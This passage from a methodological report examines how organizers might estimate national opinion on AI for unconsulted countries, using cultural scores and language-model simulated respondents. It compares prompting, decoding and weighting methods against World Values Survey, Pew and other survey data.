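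The team then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no direct link, and counted how often an ordinary regression found one, which should happen about 5% of the time. The regression found a false link in up to 77% of the simulated datasets with strong spatial clustering, and in up to 36% of those with strong clustering by ancestry. Controlling for each nation's continent, the most common kind of remedy in the literature, still left a false link in 35% of datasets with strong spatial clustering. The team also reanalysed 12 published correlations and found that, after allowing for the overlap, six were compatible with no link, including two of the six that concerned cultural values.

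Models in which the expected similarity of two nations depends on the distance between them, or on how closely related their languages are, worked better. They cut the false links to 23% under strong spatial clustering and removed the excess false links under shared ancestry, while still detecting most real links.

Other researchers object to making such controls routine. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to argue that a default control may remove a bias, do nothing, or introduce a new bias, depending on how the variables affect one another. Claessens and colleagues respond, in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, that the common controls perform badly whatever one thinks of the alternatives. Their disagreement is mostly about causes, but an organizer estimating the views of an unconsulted country only needs to know whether individualism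 predicts distrust of AI.

The overlap between neighboring countries is partly helpful for estimating views in a new country, since averaging over similar countries depends on it. But it also makes the estimated slope between values and views look better established than it is, and it inflates the results of a leave-one-country-out test, because the left-out country's neighbors remain in the data. Leaving out whole regions deals with the second problem. A model based on distance helps with the first, because its intervals widen for a country far from every consulted one.

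### Most disagreement lies within countries

Two random people from the same country often differ in their values nearly as much as two people from different countries. *Burnout among psychotherapists* reports that an earlier study by Fischer and Schwartz across 67 countries found that country explained very little of the variation in people's values. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) found much the same for the concrete examples that people attach to a value. Country also explains little of the variation in personality. In *Personality traits across countries*, which covers about 130,000 people, it accounts for between 0 and 5% of the variation in each of 30 traits, and 1.8% on average.

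National averages can be informative even when they explain little of the variation between individuals, though some critics take such figures to mean otherwise. The eleven profiles of Flanders and Nungsari differ by up to 13 points in how favorable they are to AI, which a developer would surely want to know. Yet the differences between profile averages account for just 0.7% of the variation between individuals. This percentage is small because each person answers yes or no, so even in a group where 62% are favorable, the other 38% are as far from the average as possible.

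Differences between countries are small compared with differences between people. An organizer can legitimately estimate a national average, but it will describe few people in the country well, and detecting the small gaps between countries takes large samples in the consulted countries.

Researchers can't assume that the amount of disagreement within a country is stable, either. Jackson and Medvedev, in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found it rising in some countries and falling in others, with no general trend. A cultural score says nothing about this, because it is an average. An organizer who wants to publish more than a national average needs some other source for the spread, such as the answers to related questions in a survey of that country. (Simulated respondents have a similar problem, since they tend to agree with one another too much.)

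### Links between countries and links between people

A relationship between national averages may not hold among individuals, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Hofstede himself warned against it, writing that "Cultures are not king-size individuals."

The link between individualism and views of AI may differ between people and countries. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in the two months after its launch in November 2022. They expected users from individualistic countries to be more positive, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had found that individualistic people are more positive about AI. They found the opposite. Their estimates imply that when one country scores 50 points higher than another on Hofstede's individualism scale,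 its tweets have about 35% higher odds of being negative rather than neutral, and about 14% lower odds of being positive. An organizer who applied the finding about people to countries would have adjusted their estimates in the wrong direction.

The two findings are hard to contrast directly because the researchers measured individualism in different ways and people who tweet about a new chatbot don't represent their countries. The WVS data provide a clearer contrast. Within most countries, people who are optimistic about science are more favorable to AI. But among groups of countries, the religious-traditional group is the least optimistic about science and has the highest share of people favorable to AI. Someone who had consulted only the other twenty countries would probably have estimated the share in these four at near or below the mixed group's 57%, but the actual share is 65.7%.

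Mixing the levels is tempting because surveys cover many more people than countries. A survey with 40,960 respondents estimates the link between individuals quite precisely, while 24 national averages give only a very loose estimate of the link between countries. Researchers can separate the two by splitting each person's score into the country's average and the person's distance from it. But an organizer making a national estimate needs the link between countries, which is still estimated from only 24 data points.

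This criticism doesn't apply to cultural scores when organizers use them to compare countries. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that dimensions like Hofstede's are constructs for comparing societies, so they shouldn't have to pass the tests that psychologists apply to measures of individuals. Predicting one national average from another is consistent with that view. An organizer commits the fallacy by using slopes estimated across countries to break the estimate down by age or religion, or by using a national score to fill in particular people's answers.

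### Old scores and missing scores

Many researchers still use individualism scores that originated in surveys of IBM employees in 1967 and 1973. According to *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025), Hofstede's 1980 book covered 40 countries, and he later added ten more with only 56 to 132 respondents each. The remaining scores come from later replications or expert estimates. The IBM employees were largely educated and middle class, which describes an ordinary person in France but roughly the top 5% in India.

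Hofstede argued that old scores stay usable if all countries change in parallel, because their relative positions stay the same. Komisarof and Akaliyski doubt that this has happened. In October 2023 The Culture Factor, a consultancy that sells training based on Hofstede's work, replaced his individualism scores with newer ones by his former collaborator Michael Minkov. Across 58 countries, the new scores correlate with the old at 0.75, so each set accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the other. Many researchers and trainers had treated the United States and Japan as opposites on this dimension, but they now score 60 and 62. An organizer estimating American answers from Japanese ones would get quite different results depending on which set of scores they used.

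The new scores also have a problem because they combine two methods. For 55 countries they come from a 2015 survey with seven questions on matters such as rules, religion, fame and punctuality. For another 47 they come from three WVS questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The Netherlands is the most individualist country by the first method, and Sweden is by the second. A regression that combines the scores treats two somewhat different measurements as one predictor, so a poor estimate for one of the 47 could result from its score even if the link between values and views of AI holds there. Before comparing such countries, an organizer could at least recalculate all the scores from the WVS questions alone.

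Many countries have no cultural scores. Claessens and colleagues assembled data on 269 nations and territories and found positions on the Inglehart-Welzel axes for 116 and individualism scores for 97, but income per person for 209. Countries without cultural data often have not been consulted about AI either, since a country that is difficult to survey about values is also difficult to survey about AI. The 24 samples in the provisional WVS wave, for example, include four from sub-Saharan Africa (Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and none from the former Soviet Union.

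Substitutes for a missing score, such as income, location and language, cover far more of the world and are up to date. But they are less directly related to people's views of AI than the score is, so estimates based on them need wider intervals.

### The case for a rough estimate

The same preprint also offers evidence in favor of cultural proxies. Optimism about science was associated with favorable views of AI in nine of the eleven profiles, by about 5 to 17 points per standard deviation. The link remained when the team dropped questions that weren't asked in every country, or countries surveyed later. In the leave-one-country-out test, 20 of the 24 countries scored at least 0.55, and half scored 0.67 or more. Some patterns in views of AI do hold across most countries, and an organizer who ignores them loses information.

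Flanders and Nungsari are more cautious. They advise organizations to find out what people in each setting expect of AI rather than infer a public's openness to it from one culture score or one question about trust. That is good advice where someone can pay for the research. Where nobody can, people without a rough estimate will often rely on an unstated guess, such as the assumption that the country thinks like the average of those consulted.

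The estimate needs an interval that reflects the method's errors on real countries, and the leave-one-country-out errors can supply it. If the unconsulted country is similar to 24 consulted ones, the chance that its error is no larger than the largest of theirs is roughly 24 in 25. For the five invented countries, the fitted line's largest error was 8 points, so the interval is ±8 points, but the chance that it contains the true value is only about 5 in 6.

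How far the interval can be trusted depends mostly on whether the new country is the same sort of case as the consulted ones, which an organizer can partly check before publishing. If the country's values place it in a group with several consulted members that the method predicted well, the interval is probably fair. If it resembles Bangladesh or Morocco, where relationships found in other countries did not hold, or resembles no consulted country, it is better to widen the interval considerably or give no estimate.

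Even a wide interval can be enough to answer some questions. If the estimate is that 80% of a public wants a chatbot to refuse a request, give or take 20 points, a majority very likely favors refusal. If the estimate is 58% with the same interval, it is unclear whether a majority does, and the only way to find out is to ask people there.

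## How a language model is made to answer for a country

A language model will produce an estimate from a prompt alone, even for a country that has no cultural score and resembles no consulted country. Most researchers who use language models this way build on two early papers.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed "silicon sampling". They turned the demographic details of thousands of real participants in American surveys into short first-person descriptions, and had GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, continue each description with that person's answer. In American politics, backgrounds and opinions were related in much the same way among the simulated people as among the real ones. In 2023, a team led by Esin Durmus at Anthropic simulated countries rather than individuals by adding a line before each survey question that asked how someone from a named country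 would respond. The model's answers generally shifted toward that country's real ones.

### From one question to a national estimate

Suppose a consultation on AI asked nobody in Morocco, and its organizers want a Moroccan answer to this question:

> An AI system has instructions to follow a certain rule. It concludes that breaking the rule would lead to a better result. Should it break the rule? 1 = definitely yes, 2 = probably yes, 3 = probably no, 4 = definitely no.

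Researchers first choose a role for the model. It could answer as a typical Moroccan, as a series of particular Moroccans, or as an outside observer describing the Moroccan public. The choice largely determines how many replies they need, because an observer can give the national figures in one reply, while a series of particular people takes hundreds or thousands.

If the organizers choose particular people, they write a persona for each one, put it in a prompt with the question and the scale, and record the number the model returns. They may repeat this several times for each persona, then weight the answers and average them.

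Models can favor an option on a survey scale because of its position in the list or its label, so researchers often shuffle the options between calls. Others leave the options out and let the model reply in its own words. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a program that then converts the reply into a point on the scale by comparing its meaning with reference statements. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the resulting product rankings agreed with those of human respondents about 90% as closely as people agree with their own earlier answers. Intentions to buy such products are probably easier to simulate than a country's views on AI.

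The simulated people also need to be the right mix. The people who write on the internet, and so supply much of a model's training text, differ from the general population. Argyle and colleagues therefore drew their personas from a nationally representative survey. The same correction works with population shares:

estimate = Σ (group's share of adults × simulated share answering yes in that group)

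The figures below are invented, and "yes" combines the first two options.

| Group | Share of adults | Share of internet users | Simulated yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, city | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Under 35, countryside | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 35 and over, city | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| 35 and over, countryside | 25% | 5% | 15% |

Weighting the groups by their shares of the adult population gives an estimate of 27%. Using personas that match internet users gives 34%, although the model's answers for each group are the same in both cases. Weighting corrects only the mix of groups. If 45% of older people in the countryside would say yes, rather than the 15% in the simulation, the 27% estimate is 7.5 points too low, and the error can't be detected from the simulation alone.

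Argyle and colleagues copied their personas from real survey participants, and organizers could do the same for Morocco, which the WVS has covered. In a country with no survey, a census may give the share of the population in each age, sex and region group. It won't show how religious belief or trust in government varies across those groups, so organizers can't build personas that include stated values.

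### Four ways to put the question

The shortest prompt gives the model only a country label and asks it to play a part:

> Answer as if you are from Morocco. [Question and options.] Reply with one number only.

Adding just the country's name to the prompt raised the median between-country correlation from −0.03 to 0.52 in a European survey, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*.

A demographic persona can follow the first-person style of Argyle and colleagues, in which the model finishes the text:

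> I am a 42-year-old man. I live in a village in northern Morocco. I left school at twelve and I work on a farm. I pray every day. When someone asks me whether an AI system should break a rule to get a better result, and I must choose between "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no", I choose:

A third-person forecast drops the role-play and asks for a prediction:

> How do you think someone from Morocco would answer this question? [Question and options.] Reply with one number only.

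The last prompt asks for the whole distribution of answers at once:

> Estimate how adults in Morocco would answer this question. Give the percentage who would choose each option, in whole numbers that add up to 100. [Question and options.]

The four prompts set two different tasks. With the first two, the model gives an opinion, which the organizers hope is a Moroccan one. With the last two, it makes a claim about other people, which a survey could show to be true or false.

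### Forecasting against role-play

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the framing matters. Their paper, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, appeared at a workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference. They asked four models 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Morocco and Spanish in Colombia. Besides the role-play and forecast prompts, which used only the country label, they tried one in which the user merely mentions being from the country and another that translates the question without naming a country.

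Each model gave one answer per question and prompt. For questions with ordered options, the team scored each answer by its distance from the average real respondent's answer, as a fraction of the scale's length. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with the same model's answer to the plain English question. A negative figure means the prompt moved the model's answers further from those of the country's public.

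| Model | Translation only | User mentions country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Forecasting beat role-play in all 13 combinations for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen, but in only 7 for Claude. Any mention of the country had about the same small effect on Claude. The gains are modest. For GPT-5.4, forecasting cut the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The distance could never have reached zero, because a single answer can't match a public whose members disagree.

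The test may even understate the advantage of forecasting. Every prompt, including the forecast, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. That instruction could have pulled some forecasts toward the model's default answer.

The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose values differ most from those of English-speaking countries. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for those three were worse than its default answers. Religion was the easiest subject for all four models, while trust in institutions, election fairness and corruption were hard. Whether an AI should break rules is partly a question about authority, so it may be closer to the hard subjects than to religion.

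The items on science and technology are the closest in subject to AI, and the results on them were mixed. GPT-5.4 placed Argentina and Colombia slightly above the world average in optimism about science and technology, but both are below it. It placed Morocco below the average, but Moroccans are somewhat above it.

Refusals can also skew the results. If a model declines the sensitive questions, its average covers only the easier ones. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast questions, against about 97% for GPT-5.4, and many of its refusals came in Arabic. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a smaller model built for Arabic, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its forecasts for the three Arab countries were slightly further from the real answers than its replies to the plain English questions, whereas all four general models came closer to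 the real answers when forecasting. The general models are far larger, so this is weak evidence about what a large Arabic model could do.

### Three ways to read out an answer

Given any text, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After the Moroccan question, the possible tokens include 1, 2, 3 and 4. Organizers can get percentages in three ways. They can use sampling, where a program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, then repeat the call many times and count the answers. If the model's provider reveals the four token probabilities, they can read them directly. Or they can ask for a stated distribution, as in the last of the four prompts, and use the percentages the model writes.

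Sampling many answers should give nearly the same result as reading token probabilities, because the frequency of each answer approaches its probability. But these are probabilities of the next piece of text, and they need not match the shares of a population that give each answer. Anthropic used token probabilities in its 2023 study and found that, on some questions, they were far too concentrated on one answer. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, with no country named, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy. In the real survey, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

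*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o could correctly describe a 70/30 distribution but failed to sample from it. When asked to pick between A and B with a 70% chance of A, it returned A on all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 on 78% of calls.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between two sets of percentages, which equals the share of people who would have to change their answer to make the two sets match. If 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of Moroccans chose options 1 to 4 on a survey question, a model that always answers 3 would be off by (10 + 30 + 60 + 20) / 2 = 60 points, even though option 3 is the most popular. A model that instead gives a distribution of 15%, 25%, 35% and 25% would be off by only 10 points.

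Jang and colleagues compared simulated answers with real ones on 100 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. With 100 personas per question, the simulated answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers, with no personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Using personas that matched the actual respondents didn't close the gap. In a smaller check with 50 repeated calls, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the persona method's error by 21%, but it was still much less accurate than the single request.

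A stated distribution is therefore cheaper and, on this evidence, more accurate, but it contains no individual respondents. If the organizers want to know how answers differ by age or religion, they have to ask about each group separately, and they can't see which answers to different questions tend to go together.

### Settings that change the result

Organizers who sample answers must also choose how the model picks its tokens. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested the effect of this choice with 143 World Values Survey questions and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts named no country, so the results show how technical settings affect a comparison with survey data, but not how well a model can stand in for a particular public.

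One setting was whether the program always took the most probable token (greedy decoding) or sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Another was whether the model gave a number immediately or wrote a step-by-step justification first. The measure was the average squared gap between the model's answers and a country's averages, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the same measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069.

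When a Mistral model reasoned step by step and its answers were sampled, they were 0.022 from the American averages, about as close as some Western countries are to one another. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, they were 0.188 away, nearly three times the gap between Germans and Iranians. Sampled answers were closer than greedy ones in all eight American comparisons. When Libovický sampled the answers of four models, writing out the reasoning first helped three of them but made the fourth, EuroLLM, clearly worse.

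Libovický also found that the squared gap takes about 100 samples to settle, and that most earlier studies used between 1 and 10. Mistral came closest, but its answers to different questions were more tightly linked than real people's, as if everyone who held one opinion also held all the opinions that usually go with it.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four of these choices: the model, its temperature (how random the sampling is) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the method of sampling answers on the scale. Three settings for each would give 81 versions of the same simulated survey. The organizers have no real Moroccan answers to test these versions against, so they should pick the one that works best on the consulted countries and commit to it before they see its results for Morocco.

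### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. All public chatbots have had this second stage, called post-training. Jang and colleagues found that post-training worsens the sampling problem. In OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every stage, the average distance between the model's answers and the requested distribution grew at each of three later stages, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.442.

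Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emulate or Estimate?* whether base models would therefore make better simulated respondents. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions that Pew asked Americans in 2019. The models either played individual respondents, giving 100 replies per question in their own words, or estimated the distribution of answers directly. The figures are total variation distances, averaged over the general public and six groups such as Democrats and Protestants.

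| Model | Playing respondents, base | Playing respondents, post-trained | Estimating, base | Estimating, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Guessing an equal share for each option gives an error of 0.271. The post-trained models did much worse than that when they played respondents, and the base models did about as well. On a measure that gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale, the base models did better than equal shares, with errors of 0.415 to 0.457 against 0.582. The lowest error, 0.142, came from a direct estimate by Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model.

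Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. The data is American, so it can't show whether the same happens between countries. If it does, a post-trained model will probably exaggerate how differently Moroccans and Swedes answer.

Part of the error in the role-play results may come from the scoring. A second model matched each free reply to an answer option, and it agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so most organizers have fewer options in practice. With a commercial chatbot, a direct estimate is the better option.

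### The language of the prompt

Evidence is mixed on whether prompting a model in a country's language makes its answers more like those of people there. Organizers might expect an Arabic prompt to give a more Moroccan answer because Moroccans would answer a real survey in Arabic or another local language. But when Anthropic translated its questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers stayed closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. In the comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues, translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from the target public.

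Liu, Kaneko and Chu reached a more favorable result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (AAAI 2026). They tested eight models on 144 WVS questions for ten countries, in eight languages, and asked each model to state the distribution of answers. Switching from English to the country's language improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases. The table shows averages across the eight models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

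| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Told to pretend to be from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Same, plus five of the country's real answer distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

The improvement from translation is about 0.02 in most rows, or 2% of the scale's length. For both countries, translating the question helped about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both helped more than either alone.

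Several differences could explain why the earlier test found no benefit. Anthropic used one model from 2023 and read its token probabilities, while Liu and colleagues used newer models and had them state the distribution of answers. Liu and colleagues also chose only countries that the WVS had surveyed in a single language, where the prompt's language is more informative about the respondent. An Arabic prompt doesn't distinguish Morocco from Egypt or Jordan, so it can only supplement the country's name.

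None of the eight languages is from Africa or South Asia, where many unconsulted publics live, and a model that has seen little text in a language may answer worse in it. The safest approach is to test both languages on consulted countries that share the target country's language, and count refusals as well as errors.

### Where the answers come from

A model could contain information about Moroccan opinion because its training text includes published survey results, such as tables from the WVS and news reports about them. The text also includes stereotypes, and commentary on the country by journalists, scholars and visitors, much of it about laws and leaders. A reader cannot tell from an estimate of 27% alone which of these sources produced it.

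Anthropic's study contains a clear failure on the question of whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When the prompt named Russia, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, and the accompanying text cited conservative family values and Orthodox Christian morality. In the real survey, about 31% of Russians chose that option, the same share as among Americans, and 42% chose "morally acceptable".

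In another example, the model correctly predicted that most people in Turkey would let the government stop statements that call for violent protests, and 57% of Turkish respondents took that side. But the reasons it listed were weak legal protection for speech, a history of unrest and President Erdogan's control over the media. Most of that describes the Turkish state, and the same reasoning would have misled in a country whose public disagreed with its government. A written justification also doesn't prove how the model arrived at an answer, since the model may have generated the reasons to fit.

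Nearly all the tests in this field use WVS or Pew questions, whose results have been online for years, so a good score may partly reflect recall. If nobody has asked a question about AI in a country, the model has no survey result to recall and can draw only on related surveys, commentary and stereotypes. Until the organizers publish their own results from the consulted countries, those results can't be in any model's training text. Running the Moroccan prompt on those countries first, with only the country's name changed, would show how well it works when the model has no answer to recall.

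## How closely simulated answers match real surveys

Researchers have simulated surveys in dozens of countries and compared the results with what people there answered. The largest of these tests cover moral values, life satisfaction and economic attitudes, but not AI. Some check whether a model can predict a particular person's answer, while others check whether it gets the differences between countries right, which matters more to organizers who want a national estimate.

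### Guessing one person's answer

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the International Social Survey Programme, which puts a standard questionnaire to people in many countries each year. The study drew 500 respondents for each of ten subjects, such as religion, health care and inequality. It described each respondent to a model by age, education, occupation and other details, and counted how often the model picked the same option as the person. GPT-4o matched 38.5% of answers, against 22.1% for random guessing, and the other 13 models ranged from 33.4% to 38.5%. Larger models did somewhat better, with one family rising from 33.4% at 7 billion parameters to 37.2% at 72 billion. Letting a model reason before it answered added less than one percentage point.

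It is hard to tell from the 38.5% match rate how accurate a national estimate would be. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a public choose the four options on a question, a simulation that reproduced those percentages exactly but assigned the answers at random would match only 30% of individuals (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A simulation that gave everyone the most popular option would match 40% but get the national percentages badly wrong. The sample has too few respondents to check the national percentages directly, since 500 people across 25 to 39 countries is an average of only 13 to 20 per country.

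Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, gave models more information about each person. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the 2017–2022 wave of the WVS and described each person by country and 46 other items, such as health, income, religion and confidence in the police. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B then predicted how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10. GPT and Llama missed by 1.57 points on average and Gemma by 1.80. A regression fitted to real answers from other people in the same 64 countries missed by 1.37. Nobody can fit such a regression for an unconsulted country, so 1.37 is better read as a rough lower limit on the error for these profiles than as the score of a competing method.

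The models got the direction of most relationships right but misjudged their strength. They exaggerated the benefit of education and the harm of unemployment, and underestimated the importance of income and feeling free to choose. In less developed countries, one step up the income scale goes with a larger gain in satisfaction than it does in richer ones, but all four models predicted almost the same gain in both. Simulated views of AI could easily contain the same kind of error, since optimism about science also matters more in some countries than in others.

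A third study, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, reran the Global Preference Survey with simulated respondents. The original survey measured traits such as patience and altruism in representative national samples. The researchers put each real respondent's age, gender, region and self-rated ability into a prompt, usually in the local language, and ran it on eight model versions. Within each of 74 countries, they checked whether people who scored higher on a trait in the real survey also tended to score higher in the simulation. The table gives the percentage of countries where they did. Guessing would give about 50%.

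| Trait | Average of eight versions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 98.7 | 97.3 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Patience | 97.3 | 94.6 | 97.3 | 95.9 |
| Altruism | 92.5 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
| Punishing unfairness | 85.3 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 66.2 |
| Returning favors | 83.3 | 82.4 | 89.2 | 62.2 |
| Trust | 50.7 | 85.1 | 21.6 | 24.3 |

This test is easy to pass because even a weak link counts, but GPT-4o failed it for trust in nearly four fifths of the countries. The survey measures trust by asking how well the statement "I assume that people have only the best intentions" describes the respondent, and age, gender and region probably don't predict the answer well. GPT-4o mini passed in 84% of countries with local-language prompts and in 37% with English ones. These runs aren't comparable, so they don't show that local-language prompts work better. A programming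 error made the local-language run discard every answer of 0 on this kind of item and ask again.

### Differences between countries

Life satisfaction is another test of national estimates. After adjusting for people's circumstances, Pataranutaporn's team found that countries' real satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. In the simulated answers, most countries were within half a point of the American level, and in Llama's answers nearly all were within 0.2. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, while people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe are much less satisfied than theirs would suggest. The models' estimates for the first three were close to the American level or below it, and their estimates for the other three were only a little below average. An organizer could use these estimates reasonably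 well for typical countries, but they would be poor for the unusual countries that are the main reason to want separate estimates.

Language models make a different error when they predict moral values. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the journal PNAS in 2026 by Aliah Zewail and three co-authors, compares model predictions with real answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements about six moral concerns, including care, authority and purity, from 1 to 5. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, ten times per question, and ran similar tests with Llama and Gemini Pro. The models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

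Errors in opposite directions distort a comparison between two countries more than either country's average. If a model's average is 0.2 points too high for Canada and 0.2 too low for Nigeria, its estimate of the difference is off by 0.4. An organizer who only wants to know which country's public cares more about purity could then get the order wrong.

The pattern held in two further checks, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, a news article about the paper. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underrated moral concern in non-Western countries. A different moral questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, gave the same result. However, the main sample was recruited online and may be better educated and better connected than the general population of each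 country, so some of the gap may come from who was surveyed.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports much better figures. The study had 20 models recall a country's social norms, reason about them, and score how acceptable a behavior such as divorce or tax cheating is there. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90 with the WVS, and GPT-4o reached 0.89.

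Mohammadi and his co-authors pooled 55 countries and 19 topics and calculated these correlations over all 1,045 pairs, rather than between countries on each topic. Suppose three publics rate accepting a bribe at −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), and rate divorce at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If a model gets the right six numbers but reverses the order of the countries on both questions, the between-country correlation is −1 for each question. The pooled correlation is still 0.95, because all three publics judge bribery more harshly than divorce. So a pooled 0.90 could come largely from knowing which behaviors people disapprove of, which doesn't help an organizer who has one question to estimate.

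In this test, the team also scored "don't know" and refusals as 0, the middle of the scale, which can matter for AI. A public in which many people have no opinion therefore looks moderate, and a model is scored as accurate for predicting moderate views that those people did not express.

### Harder and easier subjects

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, grouped the errors by subject. They asked GPT-4o mini questions from the WVS and its European counterpart about how justifiable various behaviors are, on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked in the languages of each country's real interviews, without naming the country, and weighted each language by its share of those interviews.

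In every language, the model's answers on taking bribes, dodging fares, cheating on taxes and claiming benefits without entitlement were near the bottom of the scale. Real publics are more lenient and differ from one another far more than the simulated ones did. The model's answers on personal matters such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality clustered around the values of rich Western countries, so the errors were larger elsewhere. Its answers on the death penalty, suicide and prostitution were consistently off in one direction for non-Western countries. The same sign of error is described in the paper as too strict for personal matters and too lenient for the death penalty group, so it isn't clear which way either error runs. Political violence was the exception, with the model's answers more permissive than the public's and more varied between countries than real answers are.

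Simulated answers also seem to match real surveys poorly on trust. It was the trait with the worst match in the simulated Global Preference Survey, and Wedgwood and colleagues had already found that trust in institutions was hard for all four of their models to simulate, while religion was easy. Purity is harder to classify because it is close to religion, yet Zewail's team found that models underrated it in most countries.

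Simulated answers may also differ from real ones on risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares lottery choices made by people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing with those of GPT-4o and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Both models chose more cautiously than the people did, though o1-mini came closer. If the caution comes from the models themselves, it could also affect simulated survey answers about how much risk an AI system should take.

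### Which countries fare worst

The tests largely agree about where the errors are largest. Wang and colleagues found that models simulated respondents in Africa less accurately than those in Europe, North America and Oceania, on the two subjects they broke down by continent. In *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation averaged 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, with the lowest figures in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Zewail's team found the largest errors in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, singles out the Middle East.

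Pataranutaporn and colleagues found larger errors in simulated answers for countries with lower income per person, lower scores on the UN's Human Development Index, fewer internet users and more inequality. Powdthavee and Geiger found much the same in their climate study. According to Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, models may be more accurate in countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden.

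The usual explanation is that rich, free and connected countries produce more of the text that models learn from. This is plausible, but these tests can't distinguish it from the alternatives, because the same countries tend to be rich, free and connected. Part of the pattern could also have nothing to do with training text. In the life satisfaction study, every method, including the regression, did worst on people who were dissatisfied with their lives, so a country with many such people would have large errors regardless of the model's training text. Correlations can also be lower where people judge nearly all of the topics in *EvalMORAAL* harshly, because the topics then differ less from one another and the same size of error lowers the correlation more.

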